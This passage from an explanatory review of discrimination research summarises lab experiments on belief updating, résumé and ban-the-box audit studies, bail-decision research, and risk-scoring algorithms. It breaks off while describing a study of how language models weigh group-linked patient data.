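Workers responded to these conditions when deciding whether to train. High-ability workers chose to train 95% of the time in the stronger group and 73% of the time in the weaker group. For medium-ability workers, the figures were 94% and 59%. Halfway through, the computer split the employers into two pools, one with the four who had hired most often from the weaker group and one with the other four, and randomly assigned workers to a pool. Workers from the weaker group who were assigned to the second pool, the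 naive employers, became 13.6 percentage points less likely to train than those assigned to the first. Medium-ability workers accounted for almost all of this difference. Because fewer of them trained, a larger share of the weaker group's remaining graduates had high ability. A certificate from that group therefore became an even better sign of ability, and the employers' mistake became more costly.

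### Five good signals

In the lab, employers had to work out for themselves what a certificate meant, but in their second experiment Campos-Mercade and Mengel told participants how strong the evidence was. They recruited 515 people in Britain through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and asked them to judge people who had taken a maths and logic test. For each candidate, participants saw a short profile and estimated the chance that he or she was in the top half. They then received five signals, each right 70% of the time, and revised their estimate after every one. Finally, they could pay £2.50 to hire the candidate, which returned £5 if the candidate was in the top half.

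Before any of this, participants learned that 65% of the top performers were men. That figure doesn't give a man's chance of being a top performer. Men also made up 67% of the 93 test-takers from whom the researchers drew the candidates, so the figure gave little reason to rate a man above a woman. Participants nonetheless began by giving men an average 52% chance of being top performers and women 43%. They may have misread the figure or already believed that men were more likely to be top performers.

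Each good signal should multiply the odds that a candidate is in the top half by 7/3, or about 2.3, but participants who moved in the right direction behaved as if it multiplied them by about 1.8. After five good signals, participants put the chance of being in the top half at 91% for men and 85% for women. Bayes' rule applied to their own starting estimates gives 98.8% and 98.2%, so the gap between men and women should have been about half a point instead of 6 points.

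Participants hired 40% of candidates overall and were about 7 percentage points less likely to hire a woman than a man. The difference was largest among candidates with five good signals, where they hired 96% of the men and 81% of the women. Someone who only wanted to maximise expected earnings would have hired anyone with more than a 50% chance. But a fairly cautious person might want to be 70% or even 84% sure, and then an estimate of 85% instead of 91% can matter.

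Campos-Mercade and Mengel split the 7-point gap by measuring how much it shrank when they accounted for participants' stated beliefs and for the beliefs that Bayes' rule would have given them. About 40% of the gap came from correct reasoning from the starting estimates, and another 40% came from updating too little. Beliefs did not explain the last 20% or so, which might reflect taste. That part is 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could also be zero. Among male participants, a gap of 6.7 points remained after accounting for beliefs, so they may be an exception, but the sample was too small to be confident about it.

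The label "Bayesian" for the first 40% of the gap describes how participants reasoned from their starting estimates, whether or not those estimates were accurate. If the estimates had little support, much of this part is inaccurate statistical discrimination. The rest of the gap also depends on the starting estimates, because slow updating creates no gap by itself. Participants were if anything slightly slower to revise their opinion of men, and if they had started from the same estimate for both sexes, they would have ended with about the same opinion of both. Correcting the starting estimates would therefore address both parts of the gap, while a lesson in updating would address only one.

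### When looking is optional

Both of these experiments put the evidence in front of the employer. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, let evaluators choose how much of it to see. They first had 200 people take a short maths and science test, and labelled the top half "Above-the-Bar". From these people they built four pools of 25 men and 25 women each:

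| Pool | Men above the bar | Women above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Men stronger | 60% | 40% |
| Women stronger | 40% | 60% |
| Both strong | 60% | 60% |
| Both weak | 40% | 40% |

Then 3,200 other participants each judged five candidates from a single pool. They knew the shares for their pool throughout and also saw trivial details about each candidate, such as a preference for lions or tigers. Half had to view five signals, each right 75% of the time, about every candidate. The other half could buy up to five signals at 5 cents each, deducted from a bonus of $7 for a correct judgment or 50 cents for a wrong one.

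Men and women did equally well overall. What mattered was how the candidate's group compared with the other group in the pool. If 60% of a candidate's own group are above the bar, the other group's figure has no bearing on that candidate's chances. Evaluators who could choose their evidence used it anyway:

| Share of the candidate's own group above the bar | Judged above the bar when the other group has the same share | Judged above the bar when the groups differ |
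|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 67% |
| 40% | 46% | 40% |

A contrast between the groups thus shifted judgments by 6 points in favor of the stronger group, whether that group was women or men. Coffman and colleagues interpret this as the exaggeration that Bordalo's model of stereotypes predicts, since a strong group looks stronger next to a weak one.

The effect was concentrated in the quarter of cases where evaluators bought no signals. In those cases, a candidate from a 60% group was 16 points more likely to pass if the other group was weaker. The median number of signals bought was two, and when evaluators bought at least one, the contrast between groups had no detectable effect on the verdict. Evaluators who bought no signals had also been more swayed by the contrast in their first impressions.

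This was a poor decision for the evaluators themselves. Someone who knows only that 60% of a group are above the bar and says "above" is right 60% of the time. A single signal raises that to 75%, because one bad signal is enough to justify changing the verdict to "below". If the candidate counts towards the bonus, the extra 15 percentage points of accuracy are worth almost a dollar, and the signal costs 5 cents. A Bayesian evaluator would always have bought at least three signals. Skipping signals did not save the participants time either, because Coffman and colleagues gave them a dull task to do for each one they skipped.

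Evaluators who had to see all the evidence got 16% of their verdicts wrong, compared with 25% for those who could skip it. The contrast between groups did not change the total number of mistakes, but it changed which candidates were misjudged. It led to more correct verdicts for candidates typical of their group, such as able candidates from the stronger group, and fewer for atypical ones. Evaluators who judged equal groups and had to see the evidence recognised able candidates from a 40% group 16 percentage points more often than evaluators who judged unequal groups and could skip the evidence.

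Requiring evaluators to see evidence did not stop the contrast between groups from affecting their opinions before the final verdict. Coffman and colleagues compared evaluators with the same first impression and found that, after two bad signals, they still rated a candidate from a 60% group 3.6 points higher if the other group was weaker. After one good signal, a candidate from a 40% group gained about 2 points less if the other group was stronger. By the fifth signal, the evidence was strong enough that the contrast had no reliable effect on final verdicts.

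### Seeing the same evidence differently

Coffman's signals were plus and minus signs, which leave much less to interpretation than a CV does. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, wanted a signal that people could misperceive, so they used dots. In each of 75 rounds, a participant learned that a fictitious person belonged to a green or an orange group and then saw a grid of black and white dots for a quarter of a second. The number of black dots was the person's true score. The participant guessed the score and then learned the right answer. The groups' average scores were 40 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the averages stayed on the screen.

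The 241 American participants, also from Prolific, showed base-rate neglect. They gave the group average a weight of about 0.18, when the blurriness of their impressions justified about 0.44. They also misread the dots, seeing the equivalent of about two too many for a member of the higher group and two too few for a member of the lower group. Esponda and colleagues attribute this misreading to representativeness, which leads people to notice whatever is typical of one group compared with another.

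The two errors push the gap in opposite directions. The table applies their estimates, from the second half of the experiment, to two people who both have a true score of 50:

| How the participant judges | Average guess, lower group | Average guess, higher group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As participants really did | 46.3 | 53.4 | 7.1 |
| Same weights, but reading the dots without distortion | 48.0 | 51.6 | 3.6 |
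| By Bayes' rule | 45.7 | 54.5 | 8.8 |

Removing the distortion halves the gap without making the guesses less accurate. Also teaching participants the right weight on the group average would make their guesses about 25% more accurate, measured by squared error, but would more than double the remaining gap. The participants discriminated about as much as a perfect statistician would have, but half of their gap came from the distortion, and their guesses were less accurate.

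Three variations of the task show where the distortion came from. In the first, participants judged members of only one group and never heard of another. Their distortion disappeared, and they read the dots more precisely. In the second, participants saw the dots before they learned the group. Their distortion faded with practice, and they discriminated less without becoming less accurate. In the third, participants never learned the group, so they treated everyone alike, and their guesses were only slightly worse than those of participants who knew it. In the original task, participants received the right answer after every round, but their distortion persisted through dozens of rounds.

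A hiring procedure can easily require recruiters to see the evidence before they learn a candidate's group, although a name or a school on a CV often reveals it. Asking each recruiter to assess only one group looks less promising. Recruiters know that other groups exist, and an earlier experiment that Esponda and colleagues cite found that people relied more on stereotypes when they judged candidates separately than when they judged them side by side.

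### Why one experiment finds too much weight and another too little

Participants in Campos-Mercade and Mengel's British online experiment stuck to the group figure, while those in Esponda's dot experiment gave it less than half the weight it deserved. *Discrimination Without Reason* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2022), an earlier version of the dot study, suggests that both sets of people trusted their own impressions over a stated statistic. In the British experiment, participants formed their own view of men and women and received the evidence about individuals as percentages. In the dot experiment, they received the group averages and formed their own impression of the individual. On this account, a manager with a gut feeling about a group will neglect a candidate's test score, and a manager who has interviewed the candidate will neglect a table of group averages.

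How people misjudge evidence also depends on its strength. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, varied signal strength far more widely than earlier experiments had. In the simplest part of the study, 500 people started from even odds and received one signal at one of 16 strengths. They overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. By the formula the researchers fitted to the answers, people treat a signal that is right 90% of the time as if it were right about 83% of the time, and one that is right 55% of the time as if it were right 56 or 57%.

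The 70% signals in the British experiment fall in the range where the formula predicts that people react too little. But it predicts a much smaller shortfall than Campos-Mercade and Mengel found, so signal strength can explain only part of their result. Augenblick's participants also always began at 50%, so they had no base rate to neglect. The pattern still suggests that an employer will make too much of a weak hint about a candidate and too little of a very informative test, which is a bad combination for an able applicant from a group with a low average.

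### Which lessons might help

None of these researchers taught their participants statistics, so the right-hand column below is a guess from the kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Its effect on the gap between groups | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking who could have earned a certificate | Widens it | Counting the able and less able graduates in each group |
| Moving too little on strong evidence | Widens it if opinions of the groups already differ | Calculating the estimate instead of judging by feel |
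| Comparing a candidate's group with another group | Widens it | Requiring evidence about every candidate |
| Seeing whatever is typical of the group | Widens it | Judging the evidence before learning the group |
| Giving an accurate group average too little weight | Narrows it | Bayes' rule, which would widen the gap again |

The certificate problem seems the easiest to teach. Employers can solve it without a formula by counting graduates instead of group members, and the lab employers had all the numbers on their screens. Practice alone did not teach them to do this, perhaps because they never saw how the candidates they rejected would have turned out. A course that showed the outcomes for both hired and rejected candidates might do better.

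Augenblick's participants made smaller errors in both directions as they gained experience with the task, so people can learn to judge how strong a signal is. A lesson seems less likely to stop someone from seeing two extra dots. Changing the order in which the information arrives and requiring evaluators to look at the evidence both worked without any instruction.

### What the artificial tasks leave out

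The participants were mostly members of the public who completed on-screen tasks for a few pounds or dollars. Coffman and colleagues paid a bonus to one evaluator in ten, based on one of the five candidates that evaluator had judged. A signal worth almost a dollar if the candidate counted toward the bonus was therefore worth about 2 cents on average when the evaluator decided whether to buy it. A recruiter who has to live with a bad hire for years has stronger reasons to seek information about a candidate, but also less time and more applications to read.

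Carelessness does not seem to explain the results. Coffman's evaluators moved their estimates in the right direction after 92% of signals, and 97% of their verdicts agreed with their own stated probabilities. Augenblick and colleagues also found their pattern where the stakes were high. In more than 5 million sports bets and in prices of options on the American stock market, beliefs moved too much when an event was far off and news carried little information about it, and too little near the end, when news carried a lot. However, market prices reflect many traders, so they are weak evidence of how an individual manager judges a CV.

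Participants in all these experiments also received figures from the researchers that they had no reason to doubt. Employers seldom have an accurate average for each group or know how often a reference misleads. In the Essex and dot experiments, Campos-Mercade and Mengel, and Esponda and colleagues, deliberately used colours that carried no history, to rule out dislike as an explanation. For the same reason, *Coffman's* pools replaced whatever evaluators believed about women and maths with a stated percentage. Outside the laboratory, people may not accept such a figure in place of their own beliefs. In an experiment with Black and White workers, *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) found that employers' response to accurate information about the two groups' productivity depended on the employers' implicit biases.

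## Discrimination observed in real markets and courts

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see only what people did, such as whom a company interviewed or a judge released, and must infer what those people believed.

### Matched applications

In a correspondence study, one kind of audit study, researchers randomly vary the names on fictional résumés. In 2013, for *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, Nunley, Pugh and colleagues (2015) sent about 9,400 résumés in response to advertisements for business jobs in seven American cities. Some applicants had distinctively white names, such as Cody Baker, and others had distinctively Black names, such as DeShawn Jefferson. Employers asked 18.0% of the white-named applicants and 15.2% of the Black-named applicants for an interview. A computer assigned the degrees, addresses and work histories at random,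 so the names must explain the gap.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. Nunley and colleagues found no gap among applicants with the weakest credentials and a wider gap among those with business degrees, internships or relevant experience. They took this as a sign of dislike, because good credentials should reassure an employer who is guessing at ability. The gap was also larger in jobs dealing with customers. But they could not rule out that cautious employers were avoiding a risk.

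False beliefs could produce the same pattern, because better evidence can widen a gap that false beliefs cause, as in the two-job example by Escudé and colleagues. Employers may also stop reading after the name, as Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan suggested about their 2004 résumé study. Strong credentials would then not help applicants whose names put employers off.

A gap can appear when employers like both groups equally and think them equally able on average. Suppose two matched résumés each suggest an ability of 100, but employers expect true ability to vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points in one group and 8 in the other. If the job requires 110, the first applicant has a 16% chance of meeting the standard and the second has an 11% chance. If it requires 90, the chances are 84% and 89%. The quality of the résumés that researchers choose can therefore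 determine which group seems to face discrimination. Nunley and colleagues corrected for this problem, and the correction if anything strengthened the evidence that dislike explained the gap.

### Four employers who behave alike

Bohren and colleagues show that the difficulty goes deeper than the design of any one study. In their example, with the numbers multiplied by ten, two groups have average abilities of 50 and 45. A test has a reliability of 0.8, so the score deserves a weight of 0.8 and the group average 0.2. An employer calls back members of the higher group who score at least 62.5, but members of the lower group only if they score at least 67.5. At least four kinds of employer would do exactly this:

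| Employer | Believed average of the lower group | Weight on the score | Estimated ability required (higher / lower group) | Gap in required scores after learning the true average and the right weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a false belief | 30 | 0.8 | 60 / 60 | 1.25 |
| Dislikes the lower group and thinks the groups equal | 50 | 0.8 | 60 / 64 | 6.25 |
| Dislikes the lower group and knows the true average | 45 | 0.8 | 60 / 63 | 5 |
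| Neglects the signal | 45 | 0.5 | 56.25 / 56.25 | 1.25 |

The first three employers come from the paper's example, and the fourth follows from the same formula. All four start with a gap of 5 points. Correct figures and reasoning would remove most of the gap for the first and fourth, have no effect on the third, and make the second discriminate more.

Data on how the two groups actually perform are not enough to show whether an employer acts from dislike or from a false belief. A researcher who measures the averages of 50 and 45, and assumes that the employer knows them too, will calculate that the employer demands an ability of 60 from one group and 63 from the other, and will attribute the difference to dislike. The researcher would reach the same conclusion about the third employer and the first, who has no dislike but holds a false belief about the averages.

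Bohren and colleagues reviewed how often economists had tested whether discrimination came from false beliefs. They found 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten leading journals from 1990 to 2018, of which 102 reported discrimination against at least one group. Nearly half of the papers tested whether it came from taste or from beliefs, but only seven (6.7%) tested whether the beliefs were false. Three of the 31 papers from 2014 to 2018 did so. The version of the review published in 2025 also reports that fewer than 7% of papers tested for false beliefs. Most of the other studies could not have detected false beliefs, but this does not mean that false beliefs explain the discrimination they found.

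Researchers can find out more by asking employers what they believe, by supplying the true figures and seeing whether behaviour changes, as Bohren and colleagues did in their own hiring experiment, or by varying how much evidence employers have. If the employer with the false belief sees five test results instead of one, the gap in the required score shrinks from 5 points to 1, because the group average hardly matters. For the employer who dislikes the group and thinks the groups equal, the gap shrinks only to 4.2.

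The extra evidence has to be of the same kind, such as more reviews. Adding an exam score to a school record does not work, because the employer may trust exam scores more for one group and school records more for the other. Even a clean result shows only whether the discrimination came from dislike or belief, not whether the belief was true.

### Reviews and reputations

Websites that publish a record for each user provide a natural version of the third method. In *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) posted questions on a large question-and-answer site where users rate each other's posts. They randomly assigned the posts to accounts that appeared to belong to men or women and had either no track record or a good one. Women's posts earned lower ratings than men's on new accounts but higher ratings on accounts with a good record.

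People who know that early raters marked women too low will expect more of a woman than of a man with the same past ratings. The gap between men and women can therefore reverse, whereas it would only close if good evidence about a person simply replaced the group average. In the model of Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg, this reversal implies that biased beliefs drove the discrimination. That inference depends on the model, but a uniform dislike of women would not easily explain the reversal, because a good record should not turn dislike into preference.

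Each review on Airbnb, the home-rental site, gives guests more information about a listing. Morgane Laouénan and Roland Rathelot found in 2022 that hosts from ethnic minorities charged 3.2% less than other hosts for comparable listings in the same neighbourhood. They estimated that the gap would vanish if guests had full information about a listing, which would mean that none of it came from dislike of minority hosts. They attributed about three-quarters of the initial gap to guests' inaccurate beliefs about the average quality of minority hosts' listings. They could estimate this because plentiful reviews reveal how good each group's listings are, which researchers can compare with what guests seem to have expected. The study separates true from false beliefs more clearly than any of the other field studies, though it concerns a small price gap on one website.

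Recruiters made a similar mistake about programmers. In *Identifying and Overcoming Gender Barriers in Tech*, Feld, Ip and colleagues (2022) measured the skills of people who had applied for a programming job, then paid human resources and technology professionals to predict each applicant's performance from a résumé. The men and women performed about equally well, but the professionals expected the women to do worse. They stopped expecting a difference when they also received information about applicants' aptitude or personality.

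The professionals may have judged the applicants by an average for men and women in general, much as the naive employers at the University of Essex judged graduates. But the professionals were paid to make predictions and did not hire anyone based on them.

### What employers assumed when the box disappeared

Many American job application forms used to have a box to tick if the applicant had a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws forbid the question at that stage. Employers may still run a background check later, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, who are more likely to have a record.

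For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to private employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Among employers that asked about criminal records, applicants without a conviction were 63% more likely to get a callback than those with one.

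The earlier working paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), gives callback rates at the companies that had to remove the question:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before, no conviction | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Before, with a conviction | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Before, all applicants | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| After, all applicants | 15.0% | 11% |

Companies that had never asked the question showed no such change over the same months, so the season or job market conditions are unlikely to explain it. After adjusting for changes at those companies, Agan and Starr estimate that white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. Black applicants without a record lost callbacks, and white applicants with a record gained them.

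Employers had evidently replaced the missing answer with a guess based on race, and probably a bad one. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. If employers had applied those rates and called back applicants in proportion, the figures in the table imply that they would have called about 13.5% of white applicants and 11.6% of Black applicants, a gap of 1.9 percentage points instead of the observed 4. To produce a gap as large as the real one, employers would have had to believe that roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the Black applicants had a conviction.

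This calculation is crude. The 25% and 6% cover men and women of all ages, while the invented applicants were men of 21 or 22, and employers may not call people back in proportion to risk. The estimated change in the gap is also barely statistically significant, with p-values around 0.04. But Agan and Starr also conclude that employers were relying on exaggerated impressions of real differences in conviction rates.

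Employers also seem to have been selective about which clues they used to guess who had a criminal record. They might have looked at gaps in employment, or at whether an applicant had a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma. Agan and Starr varied both, and neither mattered significantly more to employers after the laws, though the estimates are imprecise.

Studies of actual employment have had less consistent results. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that ban-the-box laws reduced employment among young Black and Hispanic men without degrees. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the unintended consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected that study's errors in the dates and places of the laws. After the corrections, the reduction remained in data from one large government survey but disappeared in data from another. Terry-Ann Craigie studied public-sector laws and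 found that the odds of public employment for people with convictions rose by close to 40%, with no sign of discrimination against young, low-skilled minority men, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*.

These results are compatible with the audit. The surveys mostly concern public employers and people who found work, whereas Agan and Starr studied callbacks from private shop and restaurant chains. Starr warned, in Mother Jones' *“Ban the Box” Helps Ex-Cons Find Work, but May Hurt Prospects* (2016), that the net effect on Black employment would vary in the real world. The audit is good evidence of how some employers fill in missing information, but weaker evidence of how the laws affected overall employment.

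Withholding other information has had similar effects. Agan and Starr review studies in which employers seemed to rely more on race where they could not use drug tests or credit checks. They also describe a retail chain that introduced a personality test on which Black applicants scored lower on average. The test changed which Black applicants got jobs, but the chain went on hiring Black applicants at the same rate. The unchanged rate suggests that managers had already been assuming roughly the right average difference between groups.

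### Whom judges release

Bail judges in the United States decide, often within minutes, whether a defendant goes free before trial. They are supposed to release most defendants while limiting the risk of new crimes and missed court dates. Unlike most hiring decisions, bail decisions give researchers both a stated goal and a record of what happened afterwards, at least for the defendants who were released.

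Comparing rearrest rates among all released defendants can mislead. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants of each race and a lenient judge releases 70. Under the lenient judge, the police rearrest 15 of the 70 white defendants and 15 of the 70 Black ones, so the judge appears to treat both races equally. Under the strict judge, they rearrest 12 of the 60 white defendants and 14 of the 60 Black ones. The ten extra white defendants whom the lenient judge released account for three rearrests, and the ten extra Black defendants for only one. The judges are accepting a 30% risk of rearrest from borderline white defendants but only a 10% risk from borderline Black ones.

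Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, applied this logic to 256,253 cases in Miami and Philadelphia, where courts assign judges more or less at random. Among all released defendants, 24.5% of Black defendants and 22.6% of white defendants were rearrested. But among those on the borderline between release and detention, white defendants were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than Black defendants. Judges therefore held Black defendants to a stricter standard than an accurate estimate of risk would justify. The standard errors are 10 to 12 points, so the direction of the gap is much better established than its size.

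The test detects both dislike and exaggerated fears but cannot by itself separate them. Arnold and colleagues think exaggerated fears are the better explanation. They found the same bias among Black and white judges, and none against Hispanic defendants, whose predicted risks resembled those of non-Hispanic white defendants. Black defendants, however, were overrepresented among those with the highest predicted risks. According to the paper's *Online Appendix* (2020), they were only 1.06 times as likely as white defendants to be rearrested for any crime, but 1.50 times as likely to be rearrested for a violent one. The model of stereotypes by Bordalo and colleagues predicts that people will exaggerate rare but distinctive outcomes such as violent rearrest.

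Arnold and colleagues used that model to calculate that judges would discriminate as much as they did if they modestly overestimated the average risk of Black defendants, as 28.8% instead of 23.5%. But the researchers chose the strength of the distortion to match the gap in release rates, so the match does not test the explanation.

Judges' experience offers a better test of whether a gap comes from false beliefs or dislike, since practice might correct a false belief but should do little to change a dislike. In Miami, where judges heard bail cases on occasional weekends, the borderline gap was about 50 points for judges averaging 2.5 years' experience. It was not statistically significant for judges averaging 9.5 years, or for Philadelphia's full-time bail judges. But the difference between experienced and inexperienced judges is uncertain, with p-values of 0.19 and 0.10 under the two methods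 used.

In 2020 the three economists also tightened their definition of bias, after a working paper by other researchers exposed an ambiguity in it. Their result concerns the borderline defendants of each race, who may also differ in other ways, so it does not establish that judges treated otherwise identical defendants differently.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses a broader measure in New York, comparing how often judges released Black and white defendants who posed the same actual risk. No one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the paper estimates each group's average risk by extrapolating from the most lenient judges, who released the largest share of defendants. Judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. Of this gap, 4.2 points, or 62%, remained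 between defendants who posed equal risks.

Both bias and accurate statistical discrimination contributed to the 4.2 points. Average risk was higher among Black defendants, which lowered even low-risk Black defendants' chances of release. Judges also had less precise information about Black defendants, which narrowed the gap. This narrowing fits the Aigner and Cain model, in which noisy scores help a group when most people are accepted, because New York judges release most defendants.

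In New York, experience seemed to have the opposite effect, as the gap between equally risky defendants was larger among judges who were not newly appointed. Both findings could be right, because the New York measure includes accurate statistical discrimination and the Miami test does not. With experience, judges may stop exaggerating a group difference but make fuller use of the real one. The first change would help a defendant who is safer than the group average, but the second would hurt them.

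### When the manager lowers the figure

A company's records can also be accurate but misleading. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) followed new cashiers in 34 shops of a French grocery chain. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts, so they could not choose their managers. The managers took an Implicit Association Test that measured how readily they linked North African names with poor work.

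Glover and colleagues compared each group's performance under more and less biased managers. On days with more biased managers, minority cashiers, whose names suggested North African or sub-Saharan origins, were more often absent, left earlier, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Majority cashiers did not show the same decline. The chain paid by the hour, and the researchers estimate that the managers' bias cost minority cashiers 2.5% of their pay.

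There was little sign that biased managers were openly hostile to minority cashiers, who did not report being disliked and said these managers gave them less of the unpleasant cleaning work. But minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers of all backgrounds worked better under managers they remembered. Biased managers seem to have talked to minority cashiers less, and the cashiers seem to have made less effort in response.

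Across all shifts, minority cashiers served about 2% more customers than majority cashiers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under unbiased managers, they served 9% more. Glover and colleagues think head office held minority applicants to a higher standard because it expected them to do less well after hiring. This is an inference, since they did not observe hiring decisions. From the overall averages, head office would conclude that it hired both groups to the same standard.

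If they are right, the company's forecast was correct, as were the employers' beliefs about blue workers in Coate and Loury's model, but here the workers already had the skill. Exposing the problem required comparing the same cashiers under different managers, because neither better arithmetic nor a more accurate average would have revealed it.

Managers may also assess some applicants more accurately than others. A study of salespeople on commission, presented through the American Economic Association, found that workers were generally more productive when a manager of their own race had hired them. The researchers took this to mean that unequal information in screening mattered more than dislike. Such managers' beliefs about the group average may be accurate, so they need a more reliable way to assess individual applicants.

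### How much comes from faulty statistics

No study supports a single percentage for the whole economy. Laouénan and Rathelot's estimate of three-quarters applies only to Airbnb prices. In the ban-the-box experiment, the crude calculation with true conviction rates accounts for about a third of the rise in the gap. The rest could come from employers exaggerating those rates, or from something else that affects their decisions when the answer is missing. In Miami, mistaken fears are the more likely explanation for judges' stricter standard, but dislike remains possible. The New York judges combined bias with accurate inference, and the evidence from the résumé study of college graduates points more towards dislike. Researchers have been able to measure beliefs in only a few settings, which are not a random sample of the places where people discriminate.

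False beliefs about groups are therefore a substantial cause of discrimination in several real markets, and probably the main one in some. There is much less evidence outside the laboratory that people misuse correct figures. The employer in the table who neglects the signal makes the same decisions as the one with a false belief. None of these field studies was designed to tell the two apart, although they would need different lessons.

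Both would have done better with more evidence about the individual. Before the ban, when employers could see applicants' answers about convictions, the difference in callbacks between Black and white applicants was 7%, and the employers had received no training in statistics.

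## Predictions made by computer models

A statistical model weighs the same fact the same way every time, unlike a human judge. When researchers fit one to past bail cases, the weights reflect what earlier defendants went on to do. This removes most errors in weighing the facts, but the differences between groups remain in the data.

### Bail decisions by formula

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to some of the records to predict whether a released defendant would miss a court date, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider. The model used the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. They then tested it on other defendants from the same records.

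Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. If the courts had released the same number of people but chosen those with the lowest predicted risk, missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7%. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

These figures come from a simulation that assumed jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption could be wrong if judges noticed warning signs in the courtroom that aren't in the files. But even under their most pessimistic assumption, that the most lenient judges never jailed anyone who would have turned up, more than half of the reduction in missed court dates remained.

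They also fitted a second model that predicted judges' decisions without using information about how defendants behaved. Following its predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions, with roughly half the gain of the model that predicted missed court dates. Whatever made judges depart from their usual practice, such as mood or a defendant's manner, misled them on average. Csaszar and colleagues blamed this inconsistency for making group membership a poor guide when people use it. The other half of the gain came from weighting information better than the judges did.

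Racial or ethnic minorities made up 90.1% of those jailed under the model, slightly more than the 88.9% under the judges. When Kleinberg and colleagues barred the model from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage over the judges.

### Equally risky, unequally scored

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) tested whether Black and white defendants who pose the same risk get the same treatment, which the make-up of a jail does not show. It used 595,186 New York cases and a model that did not use race, set to release 73% of defendants, as the judges had. The model recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black ones. Among defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, the gap was 7.9 points, compared with 4.2 points for the judges' decisions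 and 6.7 points for a simpler formula modelled on one that many courts use.

At this release rate, most of the 7.9-point gap comes from defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested. The paper's estimates imply that the model recommended release for 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would have done neither, it recommended release for roughly 85% of white defendants and 83% of Black defendants. The gap grew when the model recommended release for fewer people.

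A model that ignores race can produce such a gap because its inputs differ by race. Suppose that among defendants who would behave identically, 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have an earlier felony conviction, and that the model adds 15 points of risk for a conviction. This input alone then raises the average Black defendant's score by 0.10 × 15, or 1.5 points, compared with an equally risky white defendant. For any model that adds up weighted inputs, the whole gap is the sum of these products:

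$$\text{gap in scores}=\sum_k \Gamma_k\,\beta_k$$

Here Γ is the difference in input *k* between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way, and β is the model's weight on that input. The measure includes any such difference, whether it comes from biased policing or from a real difference in average risk. A real difference in average risk can produce it for the same reason that Aigner and Cain's equally able applicants got unequal estimates.

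In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) calculated that a model with twelve common inputs produced a racial gap of 2.5 points in risk scores among people who would behave the same way. They removed the gap by subtracting from each input the part that differs by race among such people, then refitting the model. The new model's squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's.

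They call this a rare "free lunch", but the extra accuracy came from correcting for the fact that a conventional model learns only from released defendants. That correction alone reduced the error by 12.5%, and removing the gap then raised it slightly. The conflict that Aigner and Cain described between the best estimate and equal treatment of equals therefore remained, but in this case resolving it reduced accuracy only a little. The method requires each defendant's race to adjust the inputs, and Arnold and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would permit that.

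### Language models and eighty examples

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer written prompts, so an employer or a hospital can ask one to judge a person without first fitting a model to data on outcomes. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) measured how well four language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.7-max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) weigh facts linked to a group.

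In the main version of the task, each prompt described two simulated patients, each with twelve numbers that had clinical-sounding names, and the model chose which patient should have priority. Eight of the numbers always contributed to a patient's risk. The other four tended to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentioned. Wu and Xiao set how much these four numbers contributed to risk, from nothing to about a third of the variance. The prompt also listed eighty other patients with their risk scores, from which the model had to work out how the numbers related to risk.

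Wu and Xiao then replaced one patient's four group-linked numbers in each pair with those the patient would have had as a member of the other group. If a model picked that patient 60% of the time with one set of numbers and 40% with the other, its *reliance* on the group-linked numbers was 20 points. They averaged reliance over 99 pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models can favour whichever patient comes first.

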